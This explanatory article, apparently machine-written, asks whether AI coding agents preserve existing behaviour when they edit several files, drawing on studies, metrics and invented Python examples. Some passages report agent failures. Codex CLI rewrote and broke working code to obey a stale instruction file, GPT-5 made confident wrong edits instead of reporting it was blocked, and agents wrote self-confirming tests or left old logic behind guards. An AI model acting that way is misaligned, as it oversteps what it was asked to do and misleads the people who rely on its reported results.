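# Can AI Models Edit Code Across Files Without Breaking What Already Works?

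## What it means for an edit to preserve behaviour

An edit to a computer program preserves behaviour when, apart from the requested change, the program gives the same results, errors and visible effects as before. A *regression* is a change after which something that used to work no longer does. Language models now make many of the edits to software, often in several files at once. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested models on 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) report that 18 current models solve between 64.0% and 89.4% of a screened subset of 500. Models can now usually make the requested change, but it is harder to establish what else their edits do.

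### The parts of a software project

A *repository* holds a project's source files and the history of every change to them. The codebases behind the SWE-bench problems average about 3,000 non-test files and 438,000 non-test lines, while the developers' own fixes change an average of 1.7 files and 33 lines. Programmers split the code into *modules*, which in Python are single files of related functions. A module's public interface is the set of functions it offers to the rest of the program or to outside users.

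A *dependency* exists when one piece of code relies on the name, form or behaviour of another. If a billing module calls a function in a users module, billing depends on users. The call appears only in the billing module, so a programmer can read the whole users module and find no mention of billing. A *breaking change* is a change to a public interface that can make code written for the old interface fail.

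An *automated test* is a small program that runs part of the project on fixed inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Many projects use *continuous integration*, a service that runs the tests whenever somebody proposes or merges a change. People usually propose changes through a *pull request*, a set of changes that the maintainers can review, discuss and merge.

A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands in a repository over many steps. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that do whole maintenance tasks by finding the relevant code, changing several files, then running the program and its tests to check the result.

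### What a client can observe

The idea of preserved behaviour comes from *refactoring*, which means restructuring code with the intention of leaving its behaviour unchanged. In *Definition Of Refactoring* (2004), Fowler says the purpose is to make code easier to understand and cheaper to modify without changing its "observable behavior". What this condition requires depends on what counts as observable. An early formulation, which *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021) traces to Opdyke, requires that the same input values give the same output values before and after. That is enough for a function that computes a square root, but it is less clear what it requires of a function that writes to a database or raises an *exception*, an error signal that interrupts the running code and stops the program unless some caller catches it.

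Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, use a wider definition. They compare what happens when a *client*, meaning any code that uses the program through its public interface, runs unchanged against the old and new versions. The edit has preserved behaviour if the client gets the same return values, printed output and exceptions, and if the run leaves the same visible state, such as the value of a public field or the rows in a database. An edit that stops the program from compiling fails. The definition excludes speed and memory use, although a slower function can break a client that works to a time limit.

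One bug from their collection shows how small the mistake can be. A Java program reads the first element of an array if a condition holds, and otherwise prints "ok". The array is empty, but the condition is false, so the program prints "ok". An automated refactoring in the code editor IntelliJ IDEA moved the check into a new function and passed the first array element to it as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it enters a function, so the new version reads from the empty array even though the condition is false, and crashes. Experienced IntelliJ developers could not understand the problem from the first bug report.

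### The find_user example

In an invented project with three files, someone opens an issue (a written bug report or request) asking for a clear error when the user being looked up does not exist. A coding agent responds by editing only the first file.

```python
# users.py, before the edit
def find_user(user_id):
    return USERS.get(user_id)      # None if there is no such user

# users.py, after the edit
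def find_user(user_id):
    if user_id not in USERS:
        raise UserNotFound(user_id)
    return USERS[user_id]

# report.py, unchanged
def report_line(order):
    user = find_user(order.user_id)
    return user.name if user else "deleted user"

# billing.py, unchanged
def send_invoices(customers):
    for customer in customers:
        try:
            user = find_user(customer.user_id)
            address = user.email if user else customer.billing_email
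            send_invoice(customer, address)
        except Exception:
            continue
```

Before the edit, `find_user` returned `None`, Python's value for "nothing here", and both of the other files handled that case sensibly. The report printed "deleted user". Now `report_line` doesn't catch the exception, so the report crashes. That is a nuisance, but someone will notice the crash the next time the report runs.

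The effect on billing is worse. Before the edit, a customer without a user account got an invoice at a separate billing address. Now `find_user` raises its exception inside the `try` block, `except Exception` catches it, and the loop moves on to the next customer without sending an invoice or showing a message. Unless a test covers such a customer, this is a *silent behaviour change*, meaning an unrequested change that no error message, compiler or existing test reveals.

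Real agents write code of this kind. Goel and colleagues took 6,728 agent patches that had solved their SWE-bench task, undid each block of changed lines in turn and reran the tests. On average, 11% of a patch's code blocks made no difference to the tests. The researchers then ran small probe programs on most of these blocks and found that 89% of those probed changed behaviour, for example by raising or swallowing an exception on nearby inputs. These changes are not necessarily harmful, since some of the blocks may serve a purpose that the tests never check. In human developers' patches, about 14% of the code blocks were unnecessary for the tests.

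### Where the request ends

A fix must change some of a program's behaviour and preserve the rest, but the person who requests it rarely specifies which behaviour must stay the same. The `find_user` issue, for example, can be read as a request for an exception or only for a better message on some screen. The person who wrote it also didn't say that the program must keep sending invoices, because nobody would think to say so.

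This difficulty remains in formal methods. A formal specification of a procedure typically states what must be true before and after the procedure runs. In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter give examples of such specifications growing long and hard to change because the style has no ready way to say that the procedure changes nothing else. They relate this to the frame problem, an older puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

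Issues on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their repositories, are much looser than that. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reporting that a function ignores its `copy` setting. To pass the grading test, a fix must issue a deprecation warning (a notice that the setting will disappear in a later version) in one exact wording. The developers settled that wording in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI asked 93 programmers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. Those figures are on the high side because the harshest of three ratings decided each case. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified all passed this screening.

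Strict tests of this kind can make a patch look worse than it is. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examines tasks whose tests would reject some reasonable, correct fixes. Of 2,434 failing patches on these tasks, 90% failed tests of the requested behaviour but broke no regression tests. The same was true of 51% of the 812 failing patches on other tasks. A low benchmark score can therefore come from a misread request, or from a request that left out what the tests require, without any damage to existing behaviour.

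The behaviour an edit must preserve is even less likely to be written down than the behaviour it should change. Once a function has enough callers, some of them will rely on almost any observable detail, such as the order of the results, the wording of an error message or a returned `None`, whether or not the documentation covers it.

### Oracles and tests

An *oracle* is whatever decides whether a result is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues sort oracles by origin in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. A formal specification can serve as an oracle. A crash is an implicit oracle, because it is obviously a fault whatever the program is for. An earlier version of the same program can supply a derived oracle. An implicit oracle is enough to catch the broken report, but not the missing invoices. Finding those takes a comparison with the old version, a test that defines who should get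 an invoice, or a person who knows.

*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs, which a tool called a fuzzer can generate automatically, and compares what they do. The method cannot by itself identify which differences were requested. In the example, it would list differences in `find_user`, the report and the billing run, without marking the first as intended. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about comparing a patch with a reference fix, since somebody still has to judge each difference against what the issue asked for.

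Most projects rely on their automated tests as the oracle. Benchmarks built from real repairs sort those tests by running them on two versions of the code. Let *before* be the code as the agent receives it, and *reference* the code after the developers' own fix. Then, for a test *t*:

- *t* is a *fail-to-pass test* if *t*(before) = fail and *t*(reference) = pass.
- *t* is a *pass-to-pass test* if *t*(before) = pass and *t*(reference) = pass.

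The benchmark then applies the agent's patch to the *before* code and runs both groups on the result. The agent has solved the task if every test passes. A failed pass-to-pass test signals a regression. Each SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing functionality still works. Benchmarks usually grade with *hidden tests*, which the agent never sees, so that it cannot write code to fit them.

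*StatePortal* (2026) points out that these labels depend on the pair of versions being compared as well as on the test, so the test's source alone does not determine them. Suppose the invented project has an old test which checks that `find_user(99)` returns `None`. If the developers' own fix kept the `None` and put the clear error somewhere else, the test is pass-to-pass, and the agent's edit breaks it. If the developers also chose to raise an exception, the test passes before their fix and fails after it, so it belongs to neither group and the agent is not penalised. Pan and colleagues, who string several real changes into one sequence, have to handle this explicitly, so they retire the old tests for any behaviour that a later developer change deliberately redefines.

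A failing test can also be a false alarm. In its unit testing guidance, Google calls a test brittle if it fails after an unrelated change that introduces no real bug, usually because the test relies on the code's internals instead of its public interface. For example, renaming a private helper function can break such a test without affecting users. A failed pass-to-pass test is therefore strong evidence of a regression, but not proof.

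### Two regression rates

Researchers count regressions in two ways, and Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, define both:

- Test-level regression rate = pass-to-pass tests that fail after the edits ÷ all pass-to-pass tests, added up over all edits.
- Instance-level regression rate = edits that break at least one pass-to-pass test ÷ all edits.

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits, and the benchmark checks each one with 400 pass-to-pass tests, which makes 40,000 test results in all.

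| What happens | Test-level rate | Instance-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| One edit breaks 300 tests, the other 99 break none | 300 / 40,000 = 0.75% | 1 / 100 = 1% |
| Thirty edits break one test each, the other 70 break none | 30 / 40,000 = 0.075% | 30 / 100 = 30% |

The second agent is ten times better by the first measure but thirty times worse by the second. A maintainer who reviews pull requests one at a time would probably prefer the first agent, because its one disastrous patch is easy to spot. Alonso and colleagues treat the test-level rate as primary because it distinguishes a patch that breaks one test from one that breaks a hundred.

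Their own experiment shows how that choice can hide part of the result. On 100 tasks, they compared a small open-weight model working unaided with the same model given a map of the tests its edits were likely to affect and instructions to write tests first. The test-level rate fell from 6.08% to 1.82%, or from 562 broken tests to 155. The instance-level rate rose slightly, from 30.2% to about a third, because the number of harmful patches barely changed (26 unaided, 25 aided) while the model submitted fewer patches overall. Two tasks account for 390 of the 407-test reduction in broken tests. On one, the unaided model broke all 322 tests and the aided model broke 12. On the other, the unaided model broke all 80 and the aided model submitted no patch.

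Failure rates from different benchmarks need careful comparison because they may measure different things. In *WideSWE* (2026), where agents coordinate changes across repositories, roughly 1% to 7% of pass-to-pass tests fail, depending on the agent, and a repository with many tests weighs more than one with few. *TensorBench* (2026), which uses a single compiler-based framework, reports that 16.1% to 36.7% of applied patches break at least one existing test. The first range is a test-level rate and the second is an instance-level rate, so the gap between them is little evidence of which agents are safer.

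If no test covers a customer without a user account, neither rate shows that `billing.py` now skips such customers. The edit counts as clean, and the next edit starts from code that already contains the fault.

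## How an edit in one file breaks another

The `find_user` edit did the most damage in `billing.py`, which the agent may never have opened. Most code is similarly used by other files. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), 103 of 150 Java files chosen for refactoring had at least one detected caller in another file of the same project.

### What an agent can miss

A coding agent usually starts by searching the repository for words from the issue and names it finds in the code. A search for `find_user` would find both callers but miss a plug-in system that builds the function's name from pieces of text while the program runs.

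The agent also has to decide that a search for callers is worthwhile. *StateHarness* (2026) describes a tool that looks up affected code for an agent. It searches when an edit changes a function's signature (its name and parameters), deletes a source file, or replaces a whole file, altering or removing definitions. It normally doesn't search when an edit changes only a function's body, as the `find_user` edit did.

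Next the agent reads some of the files it found. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, treat each edit as depending on a set of facts *C* recorded elsewhere, such as the name of a setting or the value a test expects. The agent may have a fact in its context (*R*) or remember it from training (*K*). The number of facts it has from neither source is the edit's *coherence debt*:

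*D* = |*C* \ (*R* ∪ *K*)|

For the `find_user` edit, *C* includes the fact that the billing code treats `None` as "use the separate billing address". An agent that never opened `billing.py` has a debt of at least one.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial tasks with eight groups of three files, where the files in a group had to agree on one random value. Each group had four tests. The median run lost exactly four passes for each value the researchers withheld, falling from 32 passes with none withheld to zero with all eight withheld. When the researchers supplied a value but placed it up to 128,000 characters from the edit, the agents still used it. On these tasks, agents failed because they lacked a fact, not because they had read it too long ago. But on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real repositories that models may remember from training, the share of neighbouring files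 an agent had recently read predicted success no better than chance.

An agent that lacks a fact could stop and say so. When all eight values were withheld, Claude Opus said it was blocked in 8 of 8 runs and Claude Sonnet did so in 2 of 8. GPT-5 never did, and made a confident wrong edit every time.

An agent can open the right file and still write a bad edit because it misreads the code. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted checkable claims from the reasoning of four open-weight models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench. An automated checker rejected 13.5% of the claims about existing code, compared with 5.5% of those about what the task required. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 86% of the rejections. The models mostly misdescribed what real functions or files do, and seldom invented nonexistent ones. In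 one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a `validate` method to the settings for a cache, assuming that the program's settings loader would call it. The loader validates only the top-level sections, so the method never ran and the program kept accepting invalid settings. Wang and colleagues traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false claims like this.

An agent may edit some of the places that need changing and leave the rest. *OmniCode* (2026) lists this as a failure type and gives the example of a patch that updates a program's JSON output but not its XML output. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. It fixed the symptoms that the existing tests exercised, whereas the developers had changed the whole module.

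The agent then runs some checks, often including tests it has just written, which can contain the same mistake as the code. In one *WideSWE* task, a sender and a receiver had to exchange structured information about an exception. The agent made both sides use a plain string and wrote tests that also used strings, so all the checks passed. In another task, the agent recognised that two repositories needed changes, repaired one and its test setup, and finished without changing the other.

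### Kinds of dependency

A broken dependency can cause an error or a crash, or it can silently change the program's behaviour. Which happens depends largely on whether the language checks for that kind of mismatch between the two files. In each invented example below, the unchanged file worked until somebody edited the other one.

Names and signatures tend to fail loudly. If an edit renames a function or adds a required parameter, a Java project stops compiling. Python raises an error too, but only when the program reaches the outdated call. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, give the example of a project that upgraded the JavaScript library glob from version 8 to version 10 and had to replace `glob.sync(path)` with `globSync(path)`. The dangerous case is a signature that still accepts the old call:

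```python
# transfers.py, after the edit
def transfer(target, source, amount):    # was (source, target, amount)
    ...

# refunds.py, unchanged
transfer(shop_account, customer_account, 40)
```

The refund now takes 40 dollars from the customer and pays it to the shop. Both accounts have the same type, so a type checker finds nothing wrong either.

Inheritance lets one class reuse another's methods and replace some of them with its own. The classes are often in different files, linked by a matching method name.

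```python
# exporter.py, after the edit
class Exporter:
    def redact(self, rows):              # was called clean
        return rows
    def save(self, rows):
        self.write(self.redact(rows))    # was self.clean(rows)

# customers.py, unchanged
class CustomerExporter(Exporter):
    def clean(self, rows):               # nothing calls this now
        return [without_card_number(row) for row in rows]
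```

The export still runs, but the file it writes contains card numbers. Python gives no warning. A Java compiler would report the problem if the programmer had marked the subclass's method with `@Override`, which declares that the method replaces one in the parent class.

Two programs that share a data format may have no code in common. One writes a file, a database row or a web response, and the other reads it.

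```python
# api.py, after the edit
def task_json(task):
    return {"id": str(task.id)}          # was task.id, a number

# dashboard.py, unchanged
urgent = {3, 7}
show = [t for t in tasks if t["id"] in urgent]
```

The text `"7"` is not equal to the number 7, so the dashboard shows no urgent tasks. A missing field usually raises an error, but a change to a field's type or unit can go unnoticed for a long time if the name stays the same. If the code that reads the field is in another repository, searching the whole project won't find it.

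Configuration connects code to a settings file through a piece of text.

```python
# settings.ini, unchanged:  invoice_retries = 5

# config.py, after the edit
retries = int(settings.get("max_invoice_retries", 0))   # was "invoice_retries"
```

The program doesn't find the new name in the settings file, falls back to 0, and stops retrying failed invoices. Without the default value, it would fail immediately. Validation can also make a configuration error obvious. In a three-repository *WideSWE* task, the request explicitly allowed a new setting to be null, but an agent made it accept only integers, so the program rejects a legitimate configuration.

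Ordering and timing are harder to test because the failure may come and go.

```python
# orders.py, after the edit
def place_order(order):
    queue.send("new_order", order.id)    # these two lines
    save(order)                          # were the other way round

# worker.py, unchanged, runs as a separate process
def on_new_order(order_id):
    order = load(order_id)
    if order:
        reserve_stock(order)
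```

If the worker looks for the order before the first process saves it, the worker finds nothing and reserves no stock. On a developer's machine, the worker may always be slow enough for the tests to pass.

Unwritten conventions are facts that every existing caller respects and no document records. The `None` that `find_user` used to return was one of them, and here is another:

```python
# customers.py, after the edit
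def discount(customer):
    return customer.discount or 0        # was: return customer.discount

# pricing.py, unchanged
rate = discount(customer)
if rate is None:                         # None means nothing was agreed
    rate = STANDARD_DISCOUNT
```

After the edit, customers without an agreed rate get no discount instead of the standard one. The change looks like tidying because `None` and zero both seem to mean no discount. Nothing crashes, and only someone who has read `pricing.py` would know that `None` meant the standard discount applied.

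The files an agent reads also affect the conventions it picks up. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked agents to add a feature to the task-handling part of a small web application. When the three existing task files used an alternative style and the project-handling files did not, the agents adopted that style in 347 of 360 runs. When only the project-handling files used it, the agents adopted it in 13 of 360. An agent is therefore likely to miss a convention that appears only in a more distant part of the project.

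### Following instructions that have gone out of date

Teams can write down their conventions so that an agent doesn't have to infer them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a project file called CLAUDE.md before it starts work, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads one called AGENTS.md. These files go out of date as the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a check of 356 public repositories, and 23.0% of them had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed.

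For their own experiment, they built 40 small Python projects with working tests. The code in each project consistently followed one set of conventions, but the instruction file prescribed another, such as using `print` where every module used logging. The agents had to add a feature, and the request didn't mention conventions. Each agent did every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs across all agents.

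Left to themselves, the agents followed the outdated AGENTS.md in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and never rewrote the old code, though it usually followed the file in its new code. Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 runs and rewrote working code to match the file in 20. Those rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from 9 files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced `Column`, a type with a fixed list of named values, with plain text constants. The original tests could no longer run because they import `Column`.

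Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file kept both agents from rewriting existing code. The sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list every mismatch in its final reply. With it, 91.4% of choices matched the code, up from 4.2%, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that a command hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately. One such test would be to give the agent the same outdated rule in an ordinary file.

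Every project contained a planted conflict, so 20 in 80 is not an estimate of how often Codex CLI does this in ordinary work. The sentence could also do harm halfway through a planned migration, which the experiment did not test. The instruction file may then be correct while much of the code is still old, and the agent should follow the file.

Mohammadi and colleagues also found that agents defer to written rules, and they measured the effect of a bad rule. When the written standard agreed with good existing code, agents wrote the better form every time. With no standard, they wrote it 33% of the time, and with a standard that demanded the worse form, they never did. For the conventions in that experiment, deleting an outdated rule was better than leaving it in place.

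### When a person edits the same code

An agent's knowledge of the code can also go out of date during a task, because people often work in the same files. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Touch* that users had changed the repository in 59.0% of sessions in a public collection of conversations with coding agents. They then tested what happens when such a change conflicts with the task.

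A separate agent wrote a small, plausible edit for each task, changing seven lines on average. The researchers required that the developers' own fix fail when applied on top of the edit, so the agent being tested had to notice the edit and deal with it. When that agent reached that part of the code, the test system made the edit and sent a message presenting it as the user's. The system could repeat this up to three times.

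The share of solved tasks fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models and 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 1.3, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. The two leading models had larger drops of 10 and 8 points on 25 longer tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, though that is only two or three tasks per run.

The interruption itself did little harm. Seven of the models were also tested with user edits that were compatible with the task, and their average score fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 for conflicting edits. Telling the agent about a conflicting edit didn't reliably help. Of four models tested both ways, only GLM 5.1 did better when told about the edit than when the code changed silently.

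Tan and colleagues examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved undisturbed. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with incorrect code. Keeping the user's code can be reasonable, since a real user might have changed their mind about the task, and an agent could reasonably ask whether they had. The 7.7 points are not a regression rate, because a task counts as unsolved whether the agent broke old behaviour or only failed to add the new behaviour.

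### Old code left in place

Agents also tend to keep code that the change should have removed. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' patches on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' own fixes. All five models used the same agent software, so differences in tooling could not explain the results. For the 197 tasks that involved a deletion and that all five models solved, the researchers counted how many of the developers' deleted lines each model also deleted, ignoring lines that the developers had only moved within the same function or class.

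On an average task, the models left between 28.3% and 34.8% of those lines in place. They had usually found the right file, since they edited the file containing the line in more than 92% of cases, but they removed the exact line in only about half. An automated classifier labelled 29.0% of all passing patches as "Guard-and-Go", meaning that the model kept the old logic and added a condition to steer around it. In the most common form, the new condition handles the case in the bug report and every other input still takes the old path. Suppose customers who have moved house get letters at their old address, because the program reads addresses from an outdated cache:

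```python
# the developers' fix
def address(customer):
    return db.load_address(customer.id)

# a patch that guards the old code
def address(customer):
    if customer.has_moved:
        return db.load_address(customer.id)
    return ADDRESS_CACHE[customer.id]
```

Leftover code is mere clutter only if no input can reach it. In this example, a customer who corrected a misspelt street still gets letters at the wrong address, so the fix is incomplete. This is not yet a regression, because those letters went to the wrong address before the edit too. It would become one if someone later stopped updating the cache, thinking that nothing reads it. In other cases, other callers need the old path, so keeping it is safer. The developers' patch is one of several correct solutions, so keeping a line they deleted is not in itself an error.

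Ordinary tests seldom show whether a model has removed the old code it should have. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks where much of the fix was deleting code and added a check that a particular piece of old code was gone. Four newer models made 136 attempts, of which 86 passed the original tests, but 29 of those 86 still contained the old code. The check inspects only the source text, so it doesn't show how many of the 29 would misbehave when run.

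Deleting code more readily may remove old faults that would otherwise stay, but it can also break code that worked. The same researchers built CanItDelete, a set of 200 tasks that consist only of removing code from one file. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks even when the prompt gave it the exact lines to remove, mostly because it deleted too much or added code. After training on extra deletion examples, a small model left required deletions unfinished in 66.5% of tasks, down from 80.4%, but it removed too much in 16.8%, up from 10.6%.

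### Do more files mean more missed files?

According to *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), the developers' fix changes at least two files in 85.6% of tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark but in only 14.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence that an agent can find every file a larger change affects.

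The most direct measurement of missed files comes from *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compares how many files developers and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, edited in 170 large refactorings across seven languages. The distributions match up to about five files, then diverge. The 90th percentile is about 20 files for the developers' patches and about 10 for the agents'. The agents often found the central files but stopped before updating the outlying call sites, configuration and test data.

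Counting edited files can mislead, because an agent may edit the right number of files but the wrong ones, or find a correct solution that needs fewer. But other studies describe the same kind of unfinished work. Luo and colleagues gave agents 203 library upgrades that required changes to the project's own code. In the failed attempts, agents often updated some affected files and missed others. In *WideSWE*, where each task covers a whole repository, agents failed to recognise part of the necessary work in 21% to 38% of unsolved runs, depending on the model and agent software.

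None of these studies separates the effect of the number of files from the effect of task difficulty. A change that touches 20 files is usually harder in other ways too. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that pass rates fall as agents edit more files, and gives the greater difficulty of those tasks as a likely reason. *WideSWE* compares tasks that span two repositories with different tasks that span three, so it has the same problem.

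A second experiment in *WideSWE* comes closer, because it keeps the tasks and prompts the same. An agent attempted 89 tasks once with all the repositories together and once with a separate run for each repository. In the separate runs, it succeeded on 60% of the repositories it had wrongly left unchanged in the joint run, but on only 9% of those it had changed incorrectly. Narrowing the job thus helped mainly with omissions. The agent also lacked information about the other repositories in the separate runs, and it solved slightly fewer tasks overall (32 instead of 36), despite making about three times as many model requests.

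*RepoMirage* (2026) instead alters the repository so that an agent has to trace more links between files. It moves values out of the file under repair and puts wrapper modules in front of other modules. This varies how many files the agent must read, but not how many it must change. To isolate the effect of the number of files changed, an experimenter could take one edit, such as renaming a function that is called in 20 places, and put those calls in one file, five files or twenty.

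## Finding the code and tests an edit affects

Before an agent changes `find_user`, it helps to have a list of the code that uses the function and the tests that run it. Tools can build much of that list from the source code alone. Some can also detect mismatches between files before anyone runs a test.

### Compilers and type checkers

A compiler or type checker compares each use of a name with its definition across all the files in a project. If an agent renamed `find_user` without updating its callers, Pyright, a type checker for Python, would report errors in `report.py` and `billing.py`.

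A type checker reports no error for the edit in the running example. The function used to return a user or `None`, and now it returns a user or raises an exception. Both callers can handle a user, so the types still match, and Python's type annotations can't declare that a function raises an exception. The reverse edit would be easier to catch, because a type checker reports code that reads `user.name` when `user` might be `None`.

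In Java, every caller must either catch or declare a checked exception. If `UserNotFound` were a checked exception, a Java version of `report_line` would stop compiling, which would reveal the crash. A Java version of the billing loop would still compile because its catch-all handler counts as catching the exception, so the compiler would not reveal the unsent invoices.

Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues (2023), in *CodePlan*, measured how far a model gets by following error messages. They made a first edit in each of six projects, then had GPT-4 repair whatever errors the build or the type checker reported. In one C# project, the errors led GPT-4 to 82 of the 151 blocks of code that needed changing. In another, GPT-4 never updated a constructor to fill in a new field, because leaving the field empty didn't cause a build error. In two of the three Python projects, the type checker, Pyright, reported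 no errors after the first edit, so GPT-4 made no repairs. One of those edits had added a parameter with a default value, so the old calls were still valid, even though the developers went on to change them.

An error message can also point to the wrong place. If a requested edit changes a method that overrides one in a parent class, the build reports the error in the changed method. A model that fixes the error there will undo the requested change.

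### Finding every reference

Code editors get their "find all references" command from a language server, a background program that analyses a project and matches each name to its definition. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes the protocol, originally from Microsoft, that lets the same server work with many editors and with coding agents. For `find_user`, the command lists the calls in `report.py` and `billing.py`. It leaves out comments that mention the name and unrelated functions that share it, both of which a text search would include.

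Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, asked Claude models to list every call to a chosen function. When Claude Opus 4.8 used text search on the Python library requests, about a quarter of the locations it reported were wrong. None were wrong when it used the language server, but Xu took the answer key from the same server, which nearly guarantees that result. With either tool, the model listed only about two thirds of the calls. Xu attributes the missed calls to agents stopping their search too soon.

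A language server can return an incomplete list of references without warning. In one case, Pyright at first found only a function's definition, then found 14 references once the test system had opened every source file. An agent that got the first answer could reasonably conclude that nothing used the function.

Xu also had agents rename six functions, each used in two to six files. With text search, they completed every rename. They completed 67% with a language server that returned only file names and line numbers, and 83% when it also returned the surrounding lines. In the rename that still failed, the agent had left the old name in a comment, which makes the rename incomplete but would not change what the program does.

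Agents also have to choose to use the language server. In Xu's experiments, agents with both tools used it in 0% to 6% of searches when the task was to find the file that needed fixing, and about half the time when the task was to list callers. The `find_user` issue is a request for a clearer error and doesn't mention callers, so an agent working on it may never use the language server to list them.

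Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, had the same problem with an optional call-graph tool, which agents rarely used in a pilot of 20 tasks. They then wrote the links into the source files as comments, so that an agent would see them whenever it opened the code. In the running example, a comment might look like this:

```python
# used by: report_line, send_invoices
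def find_user(user_id):
    ...
```

With these comments, OpenAI's Codex agent found all the functions that needed fixing 2.2 percentage points more often, and the variation between repeated runs fell by roughly half, but the agent read about 10% more text. The experiment measured how well Codex found the code to fix, so it is only indirect evidence that agents would check the callers of a function they had already changed.

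### Comparing public interfaces

A parser turns source code into a *syntax tree*, a nested structure that records each function, its parameters and the statements inside it. A tool can compare the public functions in the trees from before and after an edit and list any that disappeared or now take different parameters. This doesn't require building the code or running tests, and formatting changes don't affect the result.

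For `find_user`, both trees contain a function with the same name and the same single parameter, so the comparison finds no difference. It works better on the `transfer` function from the previous section, whose first two parameters changed places. Here is how the three checks deal with four edits:

| Edit, with the other files unchanged | Type checker | Find all references | Interface comparison |
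|---|---|---|---|
| `find_user` gets a new name | Reports both callers | Lists both callers, if the agent asks before the edit | Reports that `find_user` is gone |
| `find_user` raises an exception instead of returning `None` | Nothing | Lists both callers | Nothing |
| `transfer` takes the target account first | Nothing | Lists the refund call | Reports the new order |
| `task_json` returns the id as text | Nothing | Misses the dashboard, which reads the id from a web response | Nothing |

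A finer comparison could also look inside the functions and find the `raise` statement added to `find_user`. But it would also report many harmless exceptions, and it would miss exceptions raised in other functions that `find_user` calls.

Only the list of references leads the agent to `billing.py`, and the list doesn't show that anything there is wrong, so the agent still has to open the file and notice the catch-all handler.

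### The dependency graph

A *dependency graph* combines these links in one structure. Each node is a part of the project, such as a file, function, class or test. An edge runs from *a* to *b* if *a* depends on *b*. An edit to *x* can then affect any node from which a path leads to *x*:

affected(*x*) = { *n* : there is a path *n* → … → *x* }

Suppose the invented project also has a function `month_end`, which calls `send_invoices`, and a test that calls `month_end`. The path is `test_month_end` → `month_end` → `send_invoices` → `find_user`. An edit to `find_user` can make the test fail, even though the test is three steps away and doesn't mention that function. Following such indirect links is called *transitive* analysis. It finds more of the affected code but also flags more unaffected code. If most of a project calls one logging function, directly or indirectly, an edit to that function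 causes the analysis to flag most of the project.

Even direct links between pieces of code are a weak guide to what else needs changing. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) labelled 1,931 changed pieces of code from 263 bug-fixing commits in 22 Java projects, separating each fix from the further changes it required. Code directly linked to the fix, such as its callers and the functions it calls, included only about 25% of those further changes, and only about 17% of the linked code needed to change.

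Java is statically typed, so missing type information is unlikely to be the main cause. Part of the gap is unavoidable because some of the further changes were new methods, which a graph of the old code cannot contain. The labels are also uncertain, since two labellers who marked the same commits produced lists of further changes that overlapped by only 51% on average.

Stengg and colleagues improved the list by having three agents running the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash remove unlikely candidates and add missing ones. The revised list contained 38% of the necessary changes, and about 38% of its entries were correct. The agents couldn't open the rest of the repository, so a coding agent with file access might do better. In an earlier study by the same group, GPT-5 was given a simple prompt without the dependency analysis, and it named none of the necessary changes on at least half of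 the commits.

### What the graph misses in Python

A Python program often decides what to call while it is running. The plug-in system mentioned in the previous section could work like this:

```python
# plugins.py
def look_up(kind, key):
    return getattr(users, "find_" + kind)(key)
```

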